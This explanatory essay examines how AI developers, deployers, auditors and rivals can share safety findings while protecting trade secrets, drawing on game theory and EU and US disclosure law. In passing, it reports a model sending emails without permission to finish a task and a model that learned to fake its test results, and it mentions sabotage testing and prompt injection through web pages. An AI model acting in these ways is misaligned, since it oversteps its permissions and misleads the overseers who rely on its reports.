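# Sharing safety information about AI models between firms without giving away trade secrets

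## Who needs what information, and what each side keeps secret

Safety information about an AI model is anything that helps someone judge how likely the model is to do harm, such as test results, records of past failures, the design of its safeguards, and sometimes the model itself. The firm that trained the model, the firms that sell products based on it, outside auditors, and competing AI firms each hold only part of this information. Much of it is valuable, and some is valuable only as long as competitors don't have it.

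Firms have decent reasons not to publish everything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", and they want independent auditors to examine non-public material and publish conclusions. Their proposal leaves open how auditors would get access to the material and what else they would learn in the process.

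### Four parties and a hospital

The *developer* trains a model and controls its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer also has the training data, safety test results, logs of how customers use the model, incident reports, and a list of ways to get around its safeguards. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the developer can read these reasoning traces in full even where customers see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of material that could inform an audit, including board minutes and casual conversations with staff.

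The *deployer* builds a product on a model it did not train. It writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each user's request) and hears from users when things go wrong. It usually can't see how the developer tested the model or which weaknesses the developer already knows about. The developer may have a log of the model's answer, but it can't tell from the log what the user did next, such as whether a nurse acted on the answer.

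The *outside assessor* is an auditor, evaluator or government institute that examines the model. It brings tests and expertise but depends on the developer for nearly everything else. The *rival developer* trains a competing model. Rivals can use each other's safety findings because a trick that defeats one firm's safeguards may well defeat another's. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers tell each other about evaluation results, dangerous capabilities, safeguards, accidents and near misses, but give the details of training only to governments.

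Suppose a developer licenses a model to a firm that makes hospital software. The software answers clinicians' questions about drug doses and drafts discharge letters. An auditor wants to check whether the model is safe for this work, and has written 1,000 test prompts that nobody outside the auditing firm has seen. A plausible wrong answer to any of them could hurt a patient.

| Party | Wants to learn | Wants to hide |
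|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where the model fails on medical questions, and what happened in the hospitals when it did | Weights, training methods, full reasoning traces, unpublished weaknesses |
| Hospital-software firm | Whether the model is safe for dosing questions, what its known weaknesses are, when it changes | Its system prompt, its usage figures, the patient data in its logs |
| Auditor | How the model answers all 1,000 prompts, and enough about the model to interpret the answers | The prompts and the scoring rules |
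| Rival developer | Failures and attacks that could also affect its own model | Its own weights, methods and incidents |

Some items in the last column are kept secret for reasons that aren't commercial. Patient data is there because of privacy law. The developer's list of working attacks is there partly because it would help attackers if it leaked, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out. A contract that fully protected the developer's business interests could still be a bad way to handle either.

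### How much of the model an assessor sees

The usual terms for an assessor's access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines them for AI. With *black-box access*, the assessor chooses inputs and studies the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). *White-box access* is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would change the output), and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper adds a separate category, *outside-the-box access*, for documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

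These labels are fairly coarse. Charnock and colleagues classify access as black-box even when the evaluator can read reasoning traces, which can show whether the model was unable to do something or declined to do it. "Grey-box" covers everything from a single list of probabilities to nearly full access to the model's internals.

In the hospital case, black-box access lets the auditor count wrong doses. Word probabilities would also show whether the model came close to choosing the wrong dose on questions it got right. White-box access would let the auditor search systematically for phrasings that trigger errors, or fine-tune the model a little and check whether it stays cautious. Casper and colleagues think the difference matters a great deal, because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so a black-box auditor finds only the failures that the chosen questions trigger.

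Developers have a reason to resist giving auditors more access. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the more access an auditor has, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, setting resource limits aside. Disputes over how much access evaluators should get are partly about this risk. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

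### Why a test has to stay secret

The auditor's 1,000 prompts form a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark contamination happens when the questions get into a model's training data, so that the model's score overstates its ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to students seeing the exam questions and answers beforehand. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from public code. OpenAI stopped reporting the score after testing models from three developers, including its own, and finding that all of them could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems.

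*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's test score changes with the number of copies of the test in its training text. The researchers trained dozens of small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as models that had never seen the test, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to roughly zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

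It is probably unsafe to assume that a stray copy or two of the auditor's prompts does no harm. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, and larger models gained more from any given number of copies. The exposure could also be deliberate. A developer that fine-tuned its model on the 1,000 prompts with correct answers attached might get a near-perfect score from a model that still gets new questions wrong, and the hospital-software firm would have no way to tell.

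People who run benchmarks limit the exposure of their test tasks. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of puzzle tasks, requires the model providers it tests to agree not to retain the data. Even so, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 tasks that have gone through commercial interfaces as carrying "some risk of leakage". ARC Prize keeps another 120 tasks fully private for final scoring.

### Neither side can go first

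The easiest option for the auditor is to send the prompts through the developer's ordinary interface, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer then has them in plain text. The developer can promise not to log them, and may well mean it, but the auditor can't verify the promise, and the developer could still log them by accident. Some of these prompts are hard to replace. The owners of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, hold a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed, which would no longer be true after one run through an ordinary interface.

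The developer can instead send its weights to the auditor, who can then run the test in private. But this gives the model to the auditor and to anyone who breaks into the auditor's computers, and an auditing firm may not have a frontier developer's security budget.

Evaluators can test open-weight models without revealing their benchmarks, because the developers publish the weights for download. With closed models, evaluators have mostly had to share their tests with the developer. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who include staff of Google and several evaluation bodies, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unprotected weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret. Some evaluators do get weights for other kinds of test, but they tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. Secure enclaves are one attempt to run a test on a model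 without the developer disclosing the weights or the evaluator disclosing the test. They are hardware-protected areas of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read.

### What the law counts as a trade secret

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) treats almost any type of information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets nearly the same test. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it; it must have commercial value because it is secret; and whoever lawfully controls it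 must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither law gives the holder a monopoly, so a rival that discovers the same information independently is free to use it.

These definitions are broad. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) includes not just weights and algorithms but also system prompts, research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability. All four US state bills that Hattingh reviewed would have let developers redact such material from their published safety documents. The auditor's prompts plausibly qualify too, since their value as a test depends on secrecy, though a government institute that sells nothing might find it harder to show *economic* value.

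Because of the condition about reasonable measures, a developer that gave its test results to the hospital-software firm without confidentiality terms would risk losing legal protection for them. This is one reason firms tend to sign a non-disclosure agreement first. Neither definition depends on safety, so a finding that the model confuses milligrams with micrograms could be a trade secret. The EU directive protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest, but that defence is for whistleblowers and is little use for routine exchange between firms.

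### Three kinds of leak

A leak is anything a recipient learns, directly or by inference, beyond what the parties meant the arrangement to convey.

The plainest kind is *direct disclosure*, where the recipient sees the secret itself, as when the developer finds the auditor's prompts in its logs. This often happens because the fact someone needs comes attached to others. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the bundling problem and gives the example of a person who shows a driver's licence to prove their age and also shows everything else on the card. Similarly, the hospital-software firm might only want to know whether the developer's dosing test was sound, but the developer can hardly demonstrate that without revealing how it tests.

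With *inference*, the recipient sees only the permitted results but uses them to work out secret information. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access can deduce details of a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities. A developer can also learn a good deal about an auditor's test without reading any prompts if the auditor reports that the model failed 40 of the 1,000 prompts and that all 40 concerned children's doses.

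*Reuse* means using properly received information for a purpose nobody agreed to. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how weak the protection against this can be. OpenAI commissioned problems for it from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns those problems and can see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a separate set of 50. In a statement under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI describes a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI may well have kept to it, but outsiders had little way to check. Auditors who examine several developers in turn may also reuse information without noticing, by carrying know-how from one to the next.

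Trade secret law protects firms unevenly against reuse, inference and what auditors remember. In both the US and the EU, it is unlawful to use someone's trade secret in breach of a duty to limit its use, so a well-drafted contract can cover reuse as well as disclosure. Protection against inference is weaker. The US statute excludes reverse engineering from its list of "improper means", and the EU directive allows it on a lawfully acquired product unless a contract forbids it. The law is even less clear about what an auditor remembers. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for US juries, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, while the EU directive excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of their work.

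Any arrangement for sharing this information can be judged by what information it provides, how much money and work it takes, and what secrets it exposes. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor runs all 1,000 prompts through the developer's ordinary interface, and the developer promises not to keep them. From the 1,000 answers, the hospital-software firm can learn how often the model gets doses wrong on such questions, but not why. The arrangement requires some usage fees and a short contract. It also exposes the entire test to the developer, which has the most to gain from a good score.

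## When a safety finding is also a competitive secret

Suppose the developer in the hospital example discovers that its model sometimes drops a decimal point when a clinician pastes in a table of doses. Rival models may well have the same flaw. Telling the rivals would protect their users, but it would also cost the developer an advantage in selling to hospitals. The argument that firms will share such findings of their own accord goes like this:

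1. Firms hold safety information that other firms need.
2. They can separate it from whatever gives them a commercial lead.
3. Each firm gains more from receiving such information than it loses by giving it.
4. So firms will share enough of it.

Each premise is plausible for some kinds of information. The conclusion doesn't follow, though, even if all three premises are true.

### Whether rivals need each other's findings

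A rival might find the decimal-point flaw on its own, or its model might not have the flaw at all. It can also help for firms to work separately. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warns that too much exchange between government AI safety institutes could produce a research "monoculture". Similarly, if every developer copied the same faulty fix, hospitals would have the same problem whichever developer's model they used.

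Still, the premise only requires that a rival would otherwise learn of the flaw later or at greater expense. Like Kolt and colleagues, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls for developers to share incidents and near misses so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. If a flaw isn't shared, a rival's hospital customers keep getting wrong doses until the rival discovers it. A firm that hears about a flaw can design its own fix, which addresses most of the monoculture worry.

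### Whether safety information comes apart from the commercial lead

Research that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable too, so, as Thurnherr points out, it is hard to say where safety research ends and capability research begins. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability and with the computing used in training. It proposes reserving the term "safety research" for goals that are empirically separable from general capability. Some goals do seem separable in this way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes safety and capability as only partly correlated. Safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability more than general capability gains would predict.

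These correlations don't quite settle whether sharing a safety finding gives away a competitive advantage. Two scores can rise together even if learning about a safety fix wouldn't give a rival a more capable model. And a fix that does nothing for general ability can still be a commercial secret, because a hospital will pay more for software that puts decimal points in the right place. Looking at particular findings is probably more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) does this for rival countries, examining how far cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm.

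The table applies a similar test to seven items a developer might share with a rival. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a *safety classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or answers for dangerous content.

| Item | What a rival would gain | Reduced version | Safety value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreak and its fix | An attack to try on its own model, and some saved engineering time | The attack, sent once the sharer has patched its own model, with an outline of the fix | Most |
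| Safety classifier's design | A filter that runs cheaply and seldom blocks harmless requests | Its error rates and the topics it screens | Some |
| Reasoning traces | Material for copying the model's abilities | Short excerpts that show the failure | Some |
| Prompting and tooling that bring out a model's full ability | A better product | The test score, with the number of attempts and the budget | Little |
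| Parameter count | A hint about design and running costs | A size band | Nearly all |
| Failed training run | A way to avoid paying for the same mistake | The bad behaviour and how the firm noticed it | Some |
| Incident record | Sales material, and clues to the sharer's weak points | What happened and which safeguard failed, without names or dates | Most |

Safety findings are hardest to separate from trade secrets when they involve prompting and tooling. A developer testing whether its model can do something dangerous has to bring out the model's full ability, or the test will understate the danger. But the prompts and tools that do this also make the model better at paid work. A rival that receives only the score learns that the danger exists but still can't test its own model properly. Sharing detailed evaluation methods also creates a security risk, since a leak could help people misuse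 models. Thurnherr would therefore have institutes decide case by case whether to share them.

Customers dislike having harmless requests refused, so a safety classifier that makes fewer of these mistakes is also a selling point. A rival that sees the classifier's error rates learns what is achievable but still has to work out how to achieve it.

If a developer shares only chosen excerpts from a reasoning trace, a rival can't tell whether the failure they show is common. An account of a failed training run that omits the training recipe may also omit the cause of the failure. For example, if a model learned to fake its test results because of how the developer rewarded it, a rival that hears only about the faking can watch for it but doesn't know how to avoid it.

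Jailbreaks are easier to share, mainly because the developer can patch its own model before telling anyone, though this doesn't help when nobody has a fix yet. Incident records also stay fairly useful when details are removed, but there are so few frontier developers that a rival may guess whose incident it is reading about. Thurnherr would by default keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies out of an international exchange, because they could make it easier to steal a model, but accepts that less detailed reports might be shared.

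### Whether firms gain more than they lose

Suppose a firm that receives the decimal-point finding gains 10 and the firm that shares it loses 4. That loss covers lost sales, staff time, possible bad press and legal advice. Legal advice is included because, as Felstead notes, even an unfounded fear of competition law may deter firms from collaborating.

The receiving firm might not have borne all 10 units of harm that the fix prevents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little incentive to reduce them. If the receiving firm would have borne only 3 of the 10 units, the fix is worth 3 to that firm, less than the 4 the sharer loses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a similar imbalance, in which each developer counts only its own share of a common hazard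 but keeps the full gain from moving faster. The sharer could also lose well over 4 if hospitals switch to the rival once both products are equally safe.

Liability and customer pressure counter this by making firms pay for more of the harm. The premise is therefore fairly reliable for flaws that paying customers notice, such as wrong doses, but much less reliable for harms to people who aren't customers.

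### Why both firms might still withhold

The table assumes all three premises are true. Two developers each have a finding, and each decides whether to share it without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| **A withholds** | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 4 if it withholds, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get nothing, although each would have gotten 6 if both had shared. This prisoner's dilemma is why the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

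The usual reply is that developers deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two developers exchange findings every round, and if either one cheats, neither ever shares again. Let the discount factor δ be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. A firm that always shares gets 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats gets 10 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 0.4. In general, δ has to be at least what a firm loses by giving a finding divided by what it gains by receiving one, here 4/10.

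A firm that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's easily meets that threshold if exchanges happen once a year. But a high discount factor only makes sharing possible. If each firm expects the other to withhold forever, each does best to withhold too, so someone has to start the exchange.

The model also assumes two equally matched firms. Suppose instead that the leader's findings are worth 10 to the laggard, while the laggard's are worth only 3 to the leader. The leader then loses 1 in every round in which both share, so sharing isn't worthwhile for it, however patient it is. The laggard could offer something else in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technological competition, the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether this prevents a race depends on how far ahead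 the leader is.

Cheating is also hard to spot. A developer that reports no jailbreaks this quarter may have found none or may be withholding five. If the partner catches a withheld finding with probability *p*, the condition becomes δ ≥ 4/(4 + 6*p*). With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, δ has to be at least about 0.87. This is perhaps the most serious of the three problems for AI, because so much safety information comes from what firms notice internally.

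Finally, the exchange may end. If both firms know which round is the last, neither has a reason to share in it. That removes the reason to share in the round before, and so on back to the first round. An uncertain end does less damage. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental AI race that lasts at least five rounds and then stops with probability 0.2 after each one, so no player can know that a round is the last. An 80% chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.8, which would be enough to sustain sharing here. Sharing would break down if developers thought it more than 60% likely that one of them would win the race before the next exchange.

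### Lessons from computer security

Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging firms to share information about computer break-ins. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. When one firm shares, part of its spending also protects the other. In the simplest version, suppose each firm would spend 100 alone and both share half of what they learn. Each then spends about 67 and gets the equivalent of 33 from its partner, so both are as secure as before for a third less money.

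This works if somebody enforces the sharing. If each firm chooses how much to share, the only equilibrium is that nobody shares anything. When a firm shares more, its partner spends less and so has less to share in return. This result doesn't depend on rivalry, because in the model a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. Gordon and colleagues note that a firm that profited from its rival's breaches would have another reason not to share.

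They propose charging each firm for its partner's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under the best possible arrangement. Each firm then has an incentive to minimise both firms' costs. Somebody would have to verify the losses and calculate the subsidy. This is difficult for computer break-ins and would be harder for AI, where many of the losses fall on people outside both firms.

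*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. A firm that shares risks losing buyers if news of its breaches leaks. But its sharing can also make buyers trust the partner's product more. The partner then raises its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. Under these conditions, firms choose to share some information, though never all of it. If one firm's sharing lowers demand for the other's product, they share nothing. Firms share more when they are large and their products are close substitutes.

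On this account, a few large developers selling similar models should be decent candidates for sharing. But the result depends on customers knowing about the exchange and trusting the products more because of it. Felstead found very few public details about how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share information, so a hospital has little basis for that trust. The higher prices may not be good for the hospital either.

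### Whether wider sharing helps the wrong firms

Some people think wide sharing would itself be dangerous. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that indiscriminate release favours incautious developers. Even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous model. Sharing can also bring more firms close to the frontier, which puts pressure on all of them to hurry.

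Safety findings might also do harm in subtler ways. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making a model follow its developer's intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and recommends that technical papers on such techniques include a short assessment of that risk. Firms that receive shared information may also take less care themselves. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, such a firm cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%.

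*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* raises nearly the opposite concern, that careful developers will adopt published safety measures and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. The essay concedes that its weakest premise may be that higher safety standards slow a developer down. It attributes the problem to a lack of regulation and recommends more policy work to get safety standards enforced.

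Information that careless firms ignore can't directly speed them up, and if they use a fix for a model that gives wrong doses, their customers are better off. Sharing helps these firms in a dangerous way only if they take something that improves their models and leave out the safety part. That is a real possibility with prompting and tooling or a training recipe, but it is hard to see how it would happen with a jailbreak report.

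Test results are harder to share because they show rivals how capable a model is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a technology race more dangerous. In an earlier model of such a race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the more capable competitor always wins, so competitors who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins. When luck matters a fair amount, secrecy is more dangerous than openness, because competitors may wrongly believe that they are behind. Openness is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. They caution against relying too heavily on any one model of the race, including theirs.

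There is a little experimental evidence on the other side. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' unsafe choices to falling behind in the race, while their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. A developer that learns from a rival's test results that it is behind might also take more risks with safety.

Wasil and colleagues also argue for caution, since a firm can always release information later but can't take it back. This is a good reason to share a training recipe or set of prompts that makes a model much more capable with only a few recipients at first. It is a weaker reason to withhold the decimal-point flaw, since patients may be getting wrong doses from other firms' software in the meantime.

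## Model cards and other written disclosures

The developer can tell other firms about the decimal-point flaw by publishing a written description of it. Every hospital-software firm then gets the same information at the same time, and the developer doesn't have to give anyone access to its computers. But rivals can read the description too, and the developer decides what the description includes.

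### Four kinds of document

A *model card* is a short document that accompanies a model and describes its purpose and how well it works. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), when most models did a single job. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its card gave separate error rates for men and women and for older and younger people, so a buyer could see which groups the model made more errors on.

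A *system card* covers a model and the safeguards and product features around it, and for a frontier model it can run to more than a hundred pages. (Developers use "model card" and "system card" loosely.) A *safety framework* is about the company more than any one model, and sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers also send customers *private documentation*, often under a confidentiality agreement, and outsiders know least about this kind.

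Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is an example of what a frontier developer is willing to publish. It reports tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and whether it would sabotage its users' work. It includes some unflattering findings, such as that the model occasionally sent emails without permission in order to finish a task. A firm with software built on the model to draft discharge letters would want to know this. But the card describes the training data only by broad type and doesn't give the number of parameters or the amount of computing used in training.

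*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model itself.

### What EU law sends to whom

The European Union's AI Act requires different disclosures to different recipients. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the model's training content. It must give firms that intend to build on the model ("downstream providers") enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The developer must also keep a fuller technical file on training, testing and evaluation results, but has to share it only if a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from providing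 the downstream documentation and keeping the technical file unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Annex XII lists the minimum information that the hospital-software firm must get, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the longest input it accepts, what the firm needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data. Safety test results aren't on the list. The developer could therefore supply every item without mentioning the decimal-point flaw, though it would be hard to argue that the firm then had the "good understanding" of the model's limitations that Article 53 calls for. The developer might also argue that the flaw is a trade secret, since Article 53 makes this duty subject to trade secret protection.

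Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice written by independent experts. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, with tick-boxes beside each item to show who is entitled to it.

| Item | Firm building on the model | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A range of parameter counts | The number, to at least two significant figures |
| Architecture | A general description | Also the main design choices and the reasons for them |
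| Training data | Type, broad origin and method of curation | Also amounts, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and checks for unsuitable or biased material |
| Training time, computing and energy | Nothing | All three |
| Permitted uses, licence, input limits, integration | Yes | Yes |

Annex XII calls for the number of parameters, but the developer can give customers a range on the form. If the hospital-software firm needs more information to understand the model, it can ask the developer, who normally has 14 days to answer under the Code. For models with systemic risk, a separate chapter of the Code requires the developer to send the AI Office a safety report without being asked. That chapter also sets terms for external evaluators.

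Deciding who should receive information is harder when it concerns both safety and capability. Kolt and colleagues, whose proposal also reserves some information for governments, admit that it leaves unclear whether a firm should tell its rivals about a new technique for aligning a model.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. But Article 78 doesn't obviously bind customers, so a developer that sends its documentation to many software firms has to rely on its contract with each one.

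Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can therefore check a developer's file against the model, which the hospital-software firm cannot do.

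### Redaction in California and New York

Two US states, California and New York, rely more on developers publishing their documents with the sensitive parts blacked out. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027.

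California's and New York's laws are nearly identical on disclosure. The enacted California law, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the supported languages and intended uses. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and add to the report summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

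Neither law would make the developer disclose the decimal-point flaw. The risk assessments they require concern catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that gave wrong doses to one patient at a time wouldn't meet this definition, however many hospitals used it.

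Both laws let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The redaction rules don't say who, if anyone, may ask to read the unredacted information. An early draft from the New York State Senate would have given the attorney general the unredacted safety protocol on request. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version that the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to keep the unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use and five years after that. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no express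 right of access and requires developers to keep the unredacted copy for only five years. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may make rules about sending it the frameworks, and those rules could restore a right of access.

Under both laws, large developers normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

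### Who decides what is a trade secret

Hattingh objected to the draft state bills because they left developers to judge their own trade-secret claims. The final laws have the same problem, and New York's is arguably worse than its draft in this respect.

A developer might redact a genuine secret that the public needs to know. Hattingh imagines a new, highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone. The developer could redact the entire procedure and still comply with the law, but readers could not tell whether the tests were any good.

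The other danger is that a developer redacts something embarrassing that is only arguably a trade secret. Courts often decide whether information is a trade secret only when someone litigates it. Litigation is unlikely here because outsiders can't see the redacted information, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

One remedy is to make developers justify their redactions, as both laws already do. But neither law defines a sufficient justification, so "commercially sensitive evaluation method" might be enough. Another remedy is to give the regulator an unredacted copy, which only helps if the regulator reads it and can act against a bad redaction. The draft Illinois and Michigan bills would have required an outside auditor to check compliance each year, though Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to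 examine ambiguous claims.

Hattingh would therefore let the state contest redactions. The developer would submit them to the attorney general with its reasons. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way to convey the information before an updated version came out. US rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges and let members of the public petition for them. Hattingh would also forbid trade-secret redactions of anything necessary to reasonably inform the public about catastrophic risks, and considers this the more important change. Without it, the attorney general could reject false claims of secrecy but would have to accept the redaction of the testing procedure, because the procedure is a trade secret.

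There is still a decent case for strong trade secret protection. Publication can't be undone, so wrongly ordering a developer to publish does more lasting damage than wrongly accepting a redaction. Developers also have less reason to invent testing methods if they expect to be forced to publish the best ones. A state office that held every developer's unredacted documents would also be an attractive target for thieves.

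The US Constitution adds another difficulty, because courts treat trade secrets as property that the government may not take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish pesticide data. As Hattingh recounts, the agency could not publish data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise ended. The ruling depended on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the data would stay secret. In 2002, a federal appeals court found such an expectation for cigarette ingredients without any promise of secrecy, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. Hattingh concludes that states should limit AI trade-secret claims early, before developers can say they have come to rely on them.

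Most arguments for strong trade secret protection are objections to publication. They are much weaker against giving the regulator a confidential copy, where the main worry is theft. The states could require such a copy without settling the harder question of when the public interest should override a genuine secret.

Even a perfect redaction rule covers only what a developer has written. A developer that keeps its framework vague has no redactions to make or justify, and Hattingh accepts that developers would keep a lot of freedom over what to include. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" could matter more than its redaction rule, if the state enforces it.

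### What developers actually disclose

Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators to measure how much companies publish about their AI models. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 how people use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models as of May 2025. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the average by almost 10 points.

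The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses. The large frontier developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The scores aren't directly comparable, so the sharp drop in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that transparency fell as much. In 2025, 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several of them stricter. Only half as many companies submitted reports as the year before. Still, there was some backsliding. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

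The results for particular items are probably more informative than the totals.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
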